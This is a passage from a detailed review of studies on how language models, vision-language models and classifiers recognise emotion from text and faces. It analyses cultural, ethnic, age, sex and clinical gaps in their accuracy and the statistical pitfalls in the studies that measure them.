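A model with good knowledge of display norms might interpret a smile more cautiously. Researchers have begun to test models' knowledge of culture and emotion, but most of these tests don't involve reading faces.

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tests norms of expression most directly, though only in text. It compares six language models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a survey of 598 European Americans and Latin Americans. The survey covered emotions that connect people, such as friendliness and guilt, and emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger. European Americans expressed the individual emotions more strongly and Latin Americans the connecting ones. When told to answer as a European American, all six models got this backwards, even though English-language training data covers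 that group well. But for negative emotions alone, five of the six correctly rated emotions such as anger above shame and guilt.

The models also gave much less varied answers than people did. A chatbot with this weakness might apply one norm to everyone in a group, including the many who don't follow it. All six models matched the survey better when the researchers wrote the Latin American prompts in English instead of Spanish.

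*Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) also used text. Six models named the emotion in 5,250 short accounts of personal events, written by students in 15 countries in the 1990s. The correct answer was the emotion the writer reported, so the test avoids the problem of onlookers' labels. Every model did worst on events from China and Zambia, where GPT-4o's average accuracy was 62%, compared with about 75% overall. The models often labelled shame as sadness, an error that could lead a chatbot to offer comfort without addressing what the client is ashamed of.

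The researchers also told each model to answer as a person from a particular country. Matching this country to the writer's helped only sometimes. Mistral was correct on 45% of the Chinese events when it answered as a Chinese person and on 48% when it answered as a Brazilian. Telling a chatbot where a client comes from may therefore not be enough.

*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents CEDAR, a benchmark that combines a picture of an event with a short story and asks what a character feels. White lanterns, for example, suggest mourning to many people in East Asia but may look festive elsewhere. The researchers chose cases on which cultures were likely to differ, and native speakers of seven languages supplied the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy on the questions with pictures, at 41%. It reached 50% in English but only 29% in Japanese. On the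 text-only questions it averaged 47%.

Dai and colleagues found that the 17 models tended to choose high-arousal emotions, such as anger and fear, over low-arousal ones, such as sadness. If models do the same when reading faces, they would be more likely to misread clients whose distress is quiet. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

In *Modeling Cultural Bias in Facial Expression Recognition with Adaptive Agents*, Freire-Obregón, Santana and colleagues (2025) did use photographs of faces. They trained small classifiers on image features from CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, and tested them on increasingly blurred photographs of Japanese women and Western actors. But everyone in the photographs had posed a standard expression, so the test measures recognition of expressions, not knowledge of when people hide their feelings. A test of masked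 distress would need recordings of people who concealed a feeling and reported it afterwards, and none of these four benchmarks includes any.

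## Differences in accuracy across ethnic groups

Published results are mixed on whether models recognise expressions better on the faces of some ethnic groups than on others. One test of GPT-4o showed no significant difference between groups, but in another the same model recognised fear on 57.5% of Black faces and only 16.3% of Asian ones. Much of this variation comes from differences in which photographs the researchers used, how many they had of each group and how they averaged the results. The group names, such as Hispanic and Caucasian, come from the datasets and describe ancestry or appearance, not the culture in which a person grew up.

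### Opposite results for GPT-4o

*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* (Nelson et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Experimental and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 672 photographs of 43 actors. GPT-4o and Gemini labelled more than 80% of the posed expressions correctly, about as many as human judges, and Claude did worse. Accuracy did not differ significantly by the actors' race or sex.

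*From Bias to Balance* (Chhua, Hathalia and colleagues, 2024) tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on three other collections of posed photographs (RADIATE, Tarr and Chicago Face). The table gives the percentage of faces GPT-4o labelled correctly. The last row is the plain average of the seven expressions, which the paper did not report.

| Expression | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
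| Fear | 16.3 | 57.5 | 40.0 | 44.9 |
| Sadness | 46.6 | 36.7 | 56.4 | 43.9 |
| Anger | 57.8 | 77.9 | 70.0 | 68.2 |
| Surprise | 75.0 | 83.0 | 100 | 55.7 |
| Disgust | 72.4 | 89.4 | 97.4 | 85.0 |
| Happiness | 88.9 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| Neutral | 93.7 | 95.9 | 97.4 | 93.9 |
| All photographs | 76.2 | 81.1 | 84.5 | 77.1 |
| Each expression weighted equally | 64.4 | 75.5 | 78.4 | 69.1 |

The ethnic group with the lowest accuracy varied by emotion. GPT-4o was least accurate at recognising fear and anger on Asian faces, sadness on Black faces and surprise on White faces. Gemini 1.5 Pro also recognised fear much less often on Asian faces (36.7%) than on Black faces (63.1%).

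The two studies conflict less than the fear figures suggest. Nelson and colleagues' finding concerns accuracy across all expressions, and on that measure Chhua and colleagues' four groups lie within about eight percentage points of each other. A study of 43 actors could easily miss a gap of that size. Suppose 100 of the photographs show one group and 400 show another, and a model is 85% accurate on both. The difference between the two scores will still vary by chance, with a 95% margin of:

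1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 × (1/100 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.08

An observed gap of less than eight points would therefore not be statistically significant. For a single expression, with perhaps 12 photographs of one group and 50 of the other, the margin of error at 50% accuracy exceeds 30 points. The true margins are wider because photographs of the same actor are not independent. An actor who poses fear badly will probably do so in every attempt.

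Chhua and colleagues' fear result also comes from a small number of faces. The percentages for the three models in their table are all consistent with a total of 49 fearful Asian faces, of which GPT-4o would have labelled eight correctly. With so few faces, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 29%. Even 29% is far below its score on Black faces, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the actors may explain part of it. If the Asian actors posed fear less distinctly, people would also have misread it, and Chhua and colleagues did not measure how accurately people labelled the same photographs.

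### How pooled scores mislead

Chhua and colleagues' overall scores are harder to interpret than their scores for individual expressions. In the Chicago Face photographs, every Asian and Hispanic face is neutral, while some Black and White faces are happy, angry or fearful. Neutral is the easiest label for GPT-4o, which scored 95.6% on this collection and about 71% on each of the others. The overall scores for Asian and Hispanic faces therefore include many easy faces.

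Overall accuracy can differ between ethnic groups just because their test images show a different mix of expressions. Suppose a model recognises every neutral face and half of all fearful faces, whatever the person's ethnicity. It will score 90% on a group with 80 neutral and 20 fearful faces, but 60% on a group with 20 neutral and 80 fearful faces, a gap of 30 points.

In Chhua and colleagues' data, pooling all expressions hides most of the gap between GPT-4o's accuracy on Asian faces and on White faces. Its accuracy on Asian faces is only 0.9 points lower overall, but 4.7 points lower when each expression counts equally. The gap between Asian and Black faces grows from 4.9 to 11.1 points.

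In discussing their significance tests, Chhua and colleagues write that models misclassified Black and Hispanic faces more often than Asian and White ones, but their table shows the reverse for all three models it covers. Later in the same paragraph, they say that White faces were misclassified more often. They may have read the sign of the test statistic backwards, since the values they report fit the table if a positive number means more errors for the first group named.

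They also conclude that every model made the most errors on Black women, but readers cannot check this in the published table because it does not separate women from men. For example, they report that GPT-4o mistook anger for disgust 2.1 times as often on Black women as on White women in the RADIATE photographs. A model can make a specific error like this more often on one group and still be more accurate on that group overall, and GPT-4o did recognise anger more often on Black faces than on White ones. Equal accuracy would not rule out stereotyping, because a model could make equally many mistakes on two groups but call one of them angry more often. *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, by Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues, studies which emotions models attribute to people of different races and skin tones, a separate question from how often the labels are right.

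### Western and East Asian faces

The clearest evidence of a gap comes from classifiers, an older kind of software than VLMs. In *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, Li, Yeh and Huang (2023) tested the commercial system FaceReader and the open-source DeepFace on two collections of Western faces and two of Taiwanese faces. They kept only photographs on which at least 90% of human raters agreed.

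| Expression | FaceReader, Western | FaceReader, East Asian | DeepFace, Western | DeepFace, East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 100% | 95.5% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Surprised | 100% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 65.2% |
| Angry | 98.2% | 64.7% | 85.7% | 61.8% |
| Sad | 100% | 58.7% | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| All photographs | 99.6% | 89.0% | 87.1% | 76.5% |

FaceReader missed about four in ten sad East Asian faces but no sad Western ones, even with its setting for East Asian faces turned on. Li and colleagues suspect that the developers trained both systems mainly on young Western faces.

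Pooling the expressions also understates FaceReader's accuracy gap between the East Asian and Western photographs, because happy faces make up 58% of the East Asian set but only 41% of the Western one. Weighting the four expressions equally doubles the gap from about 11 points to 22.

The accuracy gap is smaller for happiness but doesn't disappear, although Li and colleagues conclude that both systems measure happiness accurately across races. DeepFace mislabelled 30 of 261 happy East Asian faces and none of 98 Western ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

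Differences between the collections complicate the comparison. FaceReader recognised 71% of sad faces in one Taiwanese collection, which used professional performers, but only 25% in the other, where two-thirds of the people were older adults. The Western collections included no older adults. Age does not explain the whole gap, since FaceReader recognised only 64% of the 39 sad faces of young East Asian people. The agreement rule also differed slightly between the groups. Raters of the Western faces chose one emotion, whereas raters of the East Asian faces scored the intensity of each emotion, and the researchers treated the highest-scoring emotion as the rater's choice.

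These results do not carry over to VLMs. In Chhua and colleagues' test, GPT-4o did better on Black and Hispanic faces than on White ones, and worse on Asian faces, so it did not simply favour Western faces.

### A test of the eyes alone

In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, test-takers see 36 photographs showing only the eye region of a face and choose which of four words best describes what each person is thinking or feeling. According to *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, people normally score between 26 and 30, and a score below 22 indicates significant impairment. The original test contains only White faces. Handley, Kubota and colleagues (2019) created a matching set of 36 Black faces in *Black "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" task*, and a Korean version also exists.

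Refoua, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026) gave all three versions to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and reported the results in *Scientific Reports*. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the study, lists GPT-4o's scores as 83.3% on White faces, 94.4% on Black faces and 86.1% on Korean faces. These percentages correspond to 30, 34 and 31 correct answers out of 36.

The highest and lowest scores differ by only four answers. If GPT-4o were equally good at both versions, a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26 by Fisher's exact test). OwnYourAI presents the result as "No Bias Detected", which is literally accurate, but a test this short would also miss a moderate bias.

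The summary gives the human average as 26.3%, but this is almost certainly a raw score of 26.3 out of 36, or 73%. Read as a percentage, it would make GPT-4o, which averaged 87.9%, more than three times as accurate as people. If the human average is 73%, GPT-4o's is about 15 points higher.

A high score on this test is also weak evidence that a model can read a whole face on a webcam. The photographs leave out the mouth, so they cannot reveal mistakes about polite smiles, and a model with a good vocabulary can eliminate some of the four words. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2026) found that GPT-4o did better than people on the original test and on a multiracial version, but worse than people when the faces were upside down. GPT-4o may therefore reach its answers differently from people, and its success on one kind of picture may not extend to others.

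### Generated faces

Artificial faces let researchers balance the groups exactly. In *Do Vision Language Models See Emotions Like Humans?*, a draft from March 2026, Tae, Park and Choi generated 240 neutral faces, 80 each of Black, Caucasian and Korean people. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, an image-editing model, to give each face five more expressions. Each group therefore has 480 images with the same mix of expressions, which removes the pooling problem in Chhua and colleagues' data. Six VLMs labelled all 1,440 images.

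| Model | Black | Caucasian | Korean | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.4% | 85.2% | 86.5% | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.9% | 77.3% | 82.9% | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75.2% | 81.9% | 84.6% | 9.4 |
| Gemma3-12B | 74.0% | 75.6% | 78.8% | 4.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 76.0% | 70.0% | 71.0% | 6.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 58.5% | 60.4% | 64.8% | 6.3 |

The models differ in which ethnic groups they read most and least accurately. Gemini did best on Black faces, the group on which Qwen3-VL did worst. None of the six models did best on Caucasian faces. With 480 images per group, chance alone could produce gaps of four to six points, and only Qwen3-VL's gap is clearly larger than that. Tae and colleagues write that the two commercial models, Gemini and GPT-4o mini, had the smallest gaps, but Gemma3-12B's was smaller. Their abstract still contains an earlier figure of 3.9 points for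 the commercial models.

Overall accuracy again understates the difference between groups. GPT-4o mini labelled every happy and neutral face correctly, and these made up a third of the images. Its overall gap of 5.6 points therefore comes entirely from the other four expressions, where the gap is 8.4 points.

Sadness was the hardest expression for four of the six models, and none of the six recognised it more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o mini recognised 25% of the sad faces, although it had labelled 193 of 200 correctly in Schmidmaier and colleagues' test with real photographs. The draft does not report accuracy on sad faces by ethnic group, which would be the most useful result for a counselling chatbot.

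In this study, the researchers scored a VLM's answer as correct if it matched the expression they had asked the editing model to produce. A thousand Korean adults rated how pleasant, activated and natural the faces looked, but they did not name the emotions. If the editing model made sadness fainter on Korean faces than on Black faces, that difference would look like an ethnic bias in the VLMs. Tae and colleagues also acknowledge that Gemini 2.5 Flash may have had an advantage because a closely related model had made the expressions.

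### Posed faces and small samples

The choice of photographs can affect accuracy far more than ethnicity does in any of these overall scores. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* reports average accuracy of about 74% on two highly controlled collections of faces, 44% on a harder one and 36% on the hardest. The VLMs tended to choose "happy" and often missed fear, disgust and anger almost completely. If one group's faces come mainly from an easy collection and another's from a hard one, the difference between collections will look like a difference between groups. Nelson and colleagues avoided this problem by taking all their faces from one collection.

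Bias can also go undetected when photographs are easy to label. If a model labels nearly every exaggerated smile correctly, its accuracy cannot differ much between groups, and a gap may appear only when expressions are faint. Li and colleagues found small gaps for happiness and large ones for sadness and anger, which fits this pattern. A client's expressions are often fainter than an actor's, and display norms may make them fainter still. The gaps could therefore be larger in counselling than in posed photographs, but none of these studies tested clients.

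The accuracy comparisons also leave out the latest models, as their newest VLMs date from 2025. The industry analyst AIMultiple has tested 2026 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, which was right about anger 12% of the time. But the test used only 70 images and did not break down results by ethnicity. It had about ten faces per expression, so dividing them among four ethnic groups would leave two or three in each, too few to measure a gap.

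### Changing the face but not the expression

To test whether a model responds to ethnicity, researchers can edit one photograph so that the person appears to belong to another group, and keep everything else the same. This counterfactual test avoids a problem with comparing photographs of different people, which is that the model may be responding to differences in how they posed.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, used this method to build a dataset called FOCUS. They chose 48 photographs of people at work and had an image-editing model produce ten versions of each, covering five ethnic groups and two genders. They instructed the model to preserve the expression, approximate age, pose, clothes, lighting and background.

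The researchers used the resulting 480 images to test social judgements, not emotion recognition. In one task, VLMs including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received two versions of the same photograph and had to choose which person seemed to earn more, have more education or be safer to approach. The researchers repeated each comparison with the order reversed and kept the result only if the model chose the same person both times. In the income comparisons, models often favoured the White man and seldom chose the Black woman, so changing only the face can change a model's answer.

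Chen and colleagues also compared FOCUS, which holds the scene constant, with VisBias, a benchmark of ordinary photographs in which clothes and backgrounds vary. They measured how far Gemini's salary estimates for each group diverged from its estimates for everyone, where zero means no difference. For Black people, the divergence was 19.4 in VisBias and 3.9 in FOCUS. Clothes and settings may therefore account for much of the apparent racial bias in estimates from ordinary photographs. But holding the scene constant does not always reduce the measured bias. For estimates of Black people's education, the divergence was larger in FOCUS (4.9) than in VisBias (2.5).

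An emotion version of this test could start with a photograph of a sad person and ask a model to label each edited copy. If the model labeled the White version "sad" and the Asian one "neutral", a difference in posing could not explain it. But the result would depend on the quality of the editing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may alter a person's expression or apparent age. A slightly raised mouth corner may hardly affect a salary estimate, but it could change an emotion label. Researchers could measure the action units in each copy and discard any copy whose expression had changed.

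## Differences in accuracy by age and sex

Emotion recognition software is consistently less accurate on the faces of older adults than on those of young adults. Differences in accuracy between men and women are usually small, but a model that is equally accurate on both can still tend to give them different labels. Most of this evidence comes from classifiers. No published test appears to measure how accurately VLMs label emotion on the faces of older adults or children.

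### Older adults

Kim, Bryant and colleagues (2021), in *Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, tested four commercial systems (Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Microsoft Face and Sighthound) on FACES, a collection of studio photographs of 171 adults who posed five emotions and a neutral face. In both 2019 and 2020, all four systems were most accurate on young adults (aged 19 to 31), less accurate on middle-aged adults (39 to 55) and least accurate on older adults (69 to 80). No system averaged above 68% on older adults. Wang (2026) reports in *Faces or Models?* that, in the ratings published with FACES, people were 76% accurate on older faces and 85% accurate on young ones. The systems were therefore probably closer to human accuracy than *Age Bias in Emotion Detection* suggests, since it compares them with a figure of at least 95% for human judges.

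Wang ran five newer open-source classifiers on the same photographs. They were between 11.7 and 15.2 percentage points less accurate on older faces than on young ones. The best classifier's accuracy fell from 92.0% on young faces to 78.2% on older ones, and the worst classifier's fell from 61.5% to 46.8%. Human raters were 8.6 points less accurate on older faces, and the drop was about the same for older and young raters.

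The kind of error depended on the training data. Two of the classifiers were trained on AffectNet and three on RAF-DB, another collection of internet photographs. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy from young to older faces.

| Expression | Trained on AffectNet | Trained on RAF-DB | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −60.7 | −9.7 | −11.3 |
| Fear | 0.0 | −37.3 | −1.9 |
| Disgust | −1.3 | −30.5 | −13.1 |
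| Anger | +2.2 | −18.7 | −11.4 |
| Sadness | −10.5 | −1.3 | −12.8 |
| Happiness | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |

The AffectNet classifiers labelled more than 90% of young neutral faces correctly but fewer than a third of older ones. They called 62% of the older neutral faces sad or angry. They also misread 56% of the older neutral faces that at least nine in ten human raters had labelled correctly. In a care home, such software could raise false alarms about residents who are sitting quietly. The RAF-DB classifiers would more often miss distress, because they failed to detect fear and anger on many older faces.

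A buyer would need the false alarm rate for each age group, because neither overall accuracy nor the equal opportunity gap for anger would show the problem. The AffectNet classifiers were the most accurate of the five on older faces, despite the false alarms. They also detected anger slightly more often on older faces than on young ones, but software that calls many resting faces angry will also detect most of the truly angry ones.

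A confidence threshold, which makes software act only on labels it scores as likely, may not solve the problem. The RAF-DB classifiers' average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.10 to 0.20 on young faces and 0.18 to 0.33 on older ones, where 0 is ideal.

### Why older faces are harder

The usual explanation is that an older face at rest can resemble a younger face with a negative expression. Anger creases the skin between the eyebrows and sadness pulls down the corners of the mouth, and wrinkles and sagging can make a relaxed face look similar. In *Bridging the gap in FER*, Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025) trained three classifiers on AffectNet and mapped which parts of the face affected their answers. The maps highlighted much the same areas for sad, angry and neutral faces: the forehead, eyes and corners of the lips. All three classifiers often labelled older neutral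 faces sad or angry. They also confused older people's sadness with disgust, which the researchers attribute to folds around the nose and mouth.

Wang writes that the new results contradict the wrinkle explanation. In one relevant result, a classifier that used only the positions of points on the face, and not the skin's texture, still lost 8.3 points on older faces. But this classifier measured how far the points had moved from their positions in the same person's neutral photograph, and it did not label neutral faces. It therefore cannot show whether wrinkles cause the errors on neutral faces.

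The RAF-DB classifiers provide better evidence that wrinkles aren't the whole explanation. They lost only about 10 points on the same wrinkled neutral faces, roughly as much as people did. Wrinkles may be the misleading cue, but the training data seem to determine whether a classifier reads them as a frown.

Another theory, that facial muscles weaken with age and make expressions fainter, does not explain the gap in the photographs Wang tested. Wang compared young and older faces whose expressions had changed the picture by similar amounts, and the classifiers still misread the older faces 1.3 to 2.4 times as often. Dementia can also change a person's expressions, but this effect is separate from normal ageing.

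AffectNet contains few older people and does not record anyone's age, so a developer cannot use its labels to check accuracy by age. *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (2021) found that only 26% of 92 face datasets included any information about age. In *Female, white, 27?* (Pahl, Rieger and colleagues, 2022), age was the strongest bias in the two algorithms tested, which did best on people under 34 and much worse on older people.

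When Wang retrained only the last layer of each classifier on older faces from FACES, the age gap in accuracy shrank to about four points or less. The earlier layers were therefore already extracting enough information to tell older people's expressions apart, but the original last layers did not use it well.

Whether VLMs have the same weakness is unknown. Schmidmaier and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini often labelled neutral faces sad, but they did not break those results down by age. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers recent models, including GPT-5.6-Luna-Pro, but it concerns the viewer's age. Its prompts tell a model to answer as someone aged 60 or older and rate the emotion a picture evokes. A direct test could use the FACES photographs to compare how often a VLM labels young and older neutral faces sad.

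### Children

Studies of children's faces also use classifiers. *A Comparative Analysis of Emotion-Detecting AI Systems* (Bryant and Howard, 2019) tested eight commercial systems in 2018 on five collections of children's photographs, using only pictures on which most human raters had agreed. Sighthound averaged 62%, compared with 76% on adults in another study. Microsoft's system scored about the same on both, at 59% and 61%. Because the adult photographs came from different collections, age may not explain all of the difference in Sighthound's scores.

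Microsoft's system recognised fear in only 16.5% of the frightened children, although every face it labelled fearful did show fear. A school or clinic that checked only how often its alerts were right would not notice how many frightened children the system had missed.

In *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026) tested five newer classifiers, all trained on AffectNet. Four of them correctly labelled at least 88% of posed studio photographs of children. On CAFE, a more varied collection of 1,192 photographs of children aged two to eight, the five scored between 49% and 64%. The same classifiers scored between 44% and 68% on AffectNet's test photographs, which mostly show adults, so the CAFE scores do not show that children are harder to read than adults.

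The study gives clearer evidence about which expressions are hard to classify. On average, the classifiers correctly labelled 46% of children with open mouths and 69% of those with closed mouths. This was partly because the two groups showed different mixes of expressions, but correcting for that still left a gap of 10 to 21 percentage points. The classifiers labelled 56% of fearful faces as surprised and only 38% as fearful. Accuracy was also about six points lower when children looked away from the camera. Such software could therefore be especially likely to misread a child who is talking, crying or avoiding eye contact.

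Spontaneous video was even harder to classify. In one collection with six emotions, the five classifiers were right between 30% and 42% of the time, while always answering "happy" would have been right 34% of the time. The classifiers labelled individual frames and took a majority vote, so they could not use the movement of the face.

Gaya-Morey and colleagues found that children's sad and angry faces were often labelled "neutral", the reverse of the error on older adults. If these errors occurred in counselling, the same software could miss a child's distress and mistake an older adult's calm for distress. The comparison is imperfect because the photographs of children and older adults came from different collections.

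Ethical concerns may help explain why VLM tests are missing for these groups. Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, tested five VLMs for bias on 5,010 faces but excluded everyone under 20 or over 69 because of concerns about including minors and the elderly.

### A VLM assessment of children's stories

*Robot-Led Vision Language Model Wellbeing Assessment of Children* (Abbasi, Dogan and colleagues, 2025) used a VLM to assess children from their stories rather than their faces. A small robot called NAO showed three picture cards to 36 children (19 boys and 17 girls, average age nine) and asked them to explain what was happening. The cards came from the Child Apperception Test, in which a psychologist looks for signs of emotional difficulty in a child's stories, such as leaving out a figure. LLaVA-1.6, a VLM small enough to run on the researchers' own computers,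 received each card with the child's words and judged whether each item on the test's checklist applied.

A trained psychologist had scored the same stories, and the model's agreement with the psychologist was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.22. Abbasi and colleagues report that the two agreed on 82% of the items that did not apply to the child's story, but on only about 13% of those that did.

The 13% figure comes from 71 matches among 536 cases. However, the study's breakdown by sex lists only 258 items that the psychologist marked positive, of which the model detected 71, or 28%. Abbasi and colleagues do not explain the larger total, but the model missed most of the psychologist's positive items using either total.

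In the same breakdown, the model matched the psychologist 93% of the time. A program that always answered "does not apply" would have matched 96% of the time, because only about 4% of the items were positive. When the model did flag an item, the psychologist agreed in fewer than one case in four.

The false positive rate was 5% for girls and 3% for boys. The difference was statistically significant both when the prompt included the child's sex (p = 0.004) and when it did not (p = 0.021). Abbasi and colleagues suggest that girls may have told more expressive stories, which could explain the difference. The share of positive items detected did not differ significantly between girls and boys.

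The p-values overstate the evidence for this gap because the test treated thousands of checklist items as independent, though they came from only 36 children. A few girls with unusually long or emotional stories could have produced much of the difference.

### Accuracy and label tilt by sex

As with ethnic groups, lower accuracy for one sex is a separate problem from mislabeling each sex in different ways. Suppose a model correctly labels 70 of 100 sad men and 70 of 100 sad women, but calls 25 of the remaining 30 men angry and 25 of the remaining 30 women happy. The model is equally accurate for both sexes, but a chatbot using it might try to calm the men down and might miss the women's distress.

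Most studies find little or no accuracy gap between the sexes. Nelson and colleagues found no significant difference by sex for GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* reports that ChatGPT-4 made nine mistakes on male faces and ten on female ones in the 2023 test, which used photographs of the eyes alone. Kim, Bryant and colleagues found little to no difference between men and women in the four commercial systems, and Hallmen, Kampa and André found none between boys and girls. Pahl and colleagues, however, found a slight sex bias.

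Label tilt has received less direct testing. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-4 and GPT-5 on written descriptions. They swapped or removed the person's sex and kept the original emotion labels, so any systematic change in a model's answers would come from that edit. This is a good design for detecting tilt, but the study used only text and did not show the models any faces.

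Malik and colleagues used faces but asked about personality. For each of 50 negative traits, they compared a VLM's probability of answering "yes" for men and for women with its average for everyone. LLaVA-1.5's probability was above average for men on all 50 traits and for women on none. Qwen2.5-VL's was above average for men on 62% of the traits and for women on 6%. These figures count the traits that leaned towards each sex and do not measure how strongly they leaned. The researchers left out words such as "happy" and "angry" because a viewer can judge them from a picture, so the results do not show whether the models call men angry more often.

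Bias can affect numerical emotion scores as well as emotion categories. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2025) tested models including Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Qwen 3 Omni on recordings of actors and of Canadian members of parliament. In each set of recordings, all but one of the models underestimated arousal more for men than for women, compared with human ratings. If this also happened in counselling, a model might rate a panicking man as calmer than an equally panicked woman. However, the recordings included voices, so the bias may not come from the face, and the human ratings may also be biased by gender.

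Training data could teach a model to associate men with anger and women with happiness. In *Less can be more*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024) estimated that women make up 28% of the angry faces in the AffectNet dataset and 60% of the happy ones.

### Older women and other combined groups

A model could work reasonably well for women and for older people on average but badly for older women. Kim, Bryant and colleagues checked whether sex explained the age gap in the four commercial systems they tested and found that it did not. But FACES includes only 57 older adults. If half are women, each sex has about 340 photographs. At 65% accuracy, chance alone could then produce a difference of about seven points between older women and older men. The true margin is wider because each person appears in 12 photographs, which are not independent of one another.

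Other combinations have even less data. Hallmen, Kampa and André found an accuracy of 53% on South Asian children, compared with 61% on White and 60% on Black children, but the South Asian group contained only ten children.

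## Faces changed by illness, disability or medication

Unlike someone who chooses to hide grief behind a smile, a person with Parkinson's disease or facial palsy may be physically unable to make the expression that software looks for. A severely depressed person's face may barely move even when they feel hopeless. Few researchers have tested software on such faces, and most of them used classifiers or older tools that locate points on the face, so there is little evidence about VLMs.

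### How each condition changes the face

Depression often slows movement, including facial movement. Girard, Cohn and colleagues (2014) filmed interviews with depressed people over the course of treatment. When symptoms were severe, people smiled less, but they also pulled down the corners of their lips less. Most coding schemes link this lip movement to sadness, so software that relies on it could detect less sadness in a client when she is most depressed.

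Reduced facial expression, known as blunted affect, is a common symptom of schizophrenia. Ann Kring and John Neale (1996) showed emotional film clips to people with and without schizophrenia. Those with schizophrenia made fewer facial expressions but reported roughly as much emotion. A blank face is therefore poor evidence that a client with schizophrenia feels nothing.

Parkinson's disease makes the facial muscles stiff and slow, a symptom called hypomimia. Bandini and colleagues (2017) filmed 17 people with the disease and 17 without it as they posed and imitated expressions. The people with Parkinson's moved their faces less, and their expressions of anger and disgust differed most from the standard ones. Dementia can reduce or increase expression. *Automated analysis of facial emotions in subjects with cognitive impairment* (Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier studies that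 found slack or reduced expression in Lewy body dementia and in Parkinson's disease with dementia, but increased expression in Alzheimer's disease.

Trevisan, Hoskyn and Birmingham (2018) pooled earlier studies and found that autistic participants made facial expressions less often and for less time than non-autistic participants, and that observers judged their expressions less accurate. But their expressions were no less intense, so making software more sensitive to faint movements would not solve the problem.

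Medication can add to these effects or cause similar ones. Antipsychotic drugs can cause stiffness like that of Parkinson's disease, and long-term use can cause tardive dyskinesia, which may involve grimacing or lip-smacking unrelated to emotion. Sedatives can make the eyelids droop and the face go slack. If a client with schizophrenia has a still face, the cause may be the illness, the drug or both. None of the software tests described below separated people by medication, so they do not show how much these drugs affect emotion labels.

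### Facial palsy

Facial palsy is weakness or paralysis of the facial muscles, often on one side. *Facial Emotion Recognition in Patients with Post-Paralytic Facial Synkinesis* (Kuttenreich, Volk and colleagues, 2022) reports that 20–30% of patients do not recover and are left with synkinesis, in which an intended movement sets off an involuntary one elsewhere in the face. The paper also cites evidence that other people see negative emotions in patients' faces even when the patients are smiling. Software is usually scored against onlookers' labels, which may therefore also be wrong for these patients.

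In *Facing Asymmetry*, Büchner, Penzel and colleagues (2024) measured how facial palsy affects emotion classifiers. They asked 36 healthy people and 36 patients with long-term palsy on one side and synkinesis to copy standard expressions. Classifiers trained on FER2013, a common photograph collection, recognised on average 97.4% of the healthy people's happy expressions but only 58.3% of the patients'. The palsy may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers filmed the two groups with different cameras and the patient group included more women.

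To isolate the effect of asymmetry, Büchner and colleagues generated 200 artificial faces and reduced the movement of the left side in steps, leaving everything else the same. For a classifier's output F for one emotion, they calculated:

score = average of ∂F/∂s over all values of s and t

Here s is the symmetry of the face, from 0 (the left side does not move) to 1 (both sides move equally), and t is how far the expression has developed. A score of zero would mean symmetry made no overall difference. The scores were positive for all 17 classifiers and all six emotions, so each classifier gave weaker answers as the face became less symmetrical. The largest score was 0.037, for surprise, which means one step towards symmetry raised the probability of "surprise" by 3.7 percentage points on average. The smallest was 0.0002, for fear.

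The simulation shows that asymmetry alone can change the output, but it left out synkinesis, which all the patients had, so real faces with palsy may be harder to classify than the simulated ones. A counselling chatbot with this weakness could raise a false alarm over a real smile or have more trouble detecting sadness.

### Dementia and facial landmarks

Many programs begin by locating facial landmarks, points that mark features such as the corners of the mouth and the edges of the eyelids. If the points are misplaced, later measurements of a smile or frown will be wrong too. In *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations*, Taati, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tested such software on recordings of 86 older adults, 44 of them cognitively healthy and 42 living in long-term care with dementia. They found that the software located landmarks less accurately on the people with dementia.

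In *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, the same team (Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to seven landmark detectors. They used 688 frontal images of the same people, eight from each person. One image showed the person lying at rest. The other seven covered the range of pain the person showed while a physiotherapist guided them through movements to find painful areas. The researchers marked 68 landmarks on each image by hand and counted a detector as successful if its root mean square error was within 5% of the face's diagonal.

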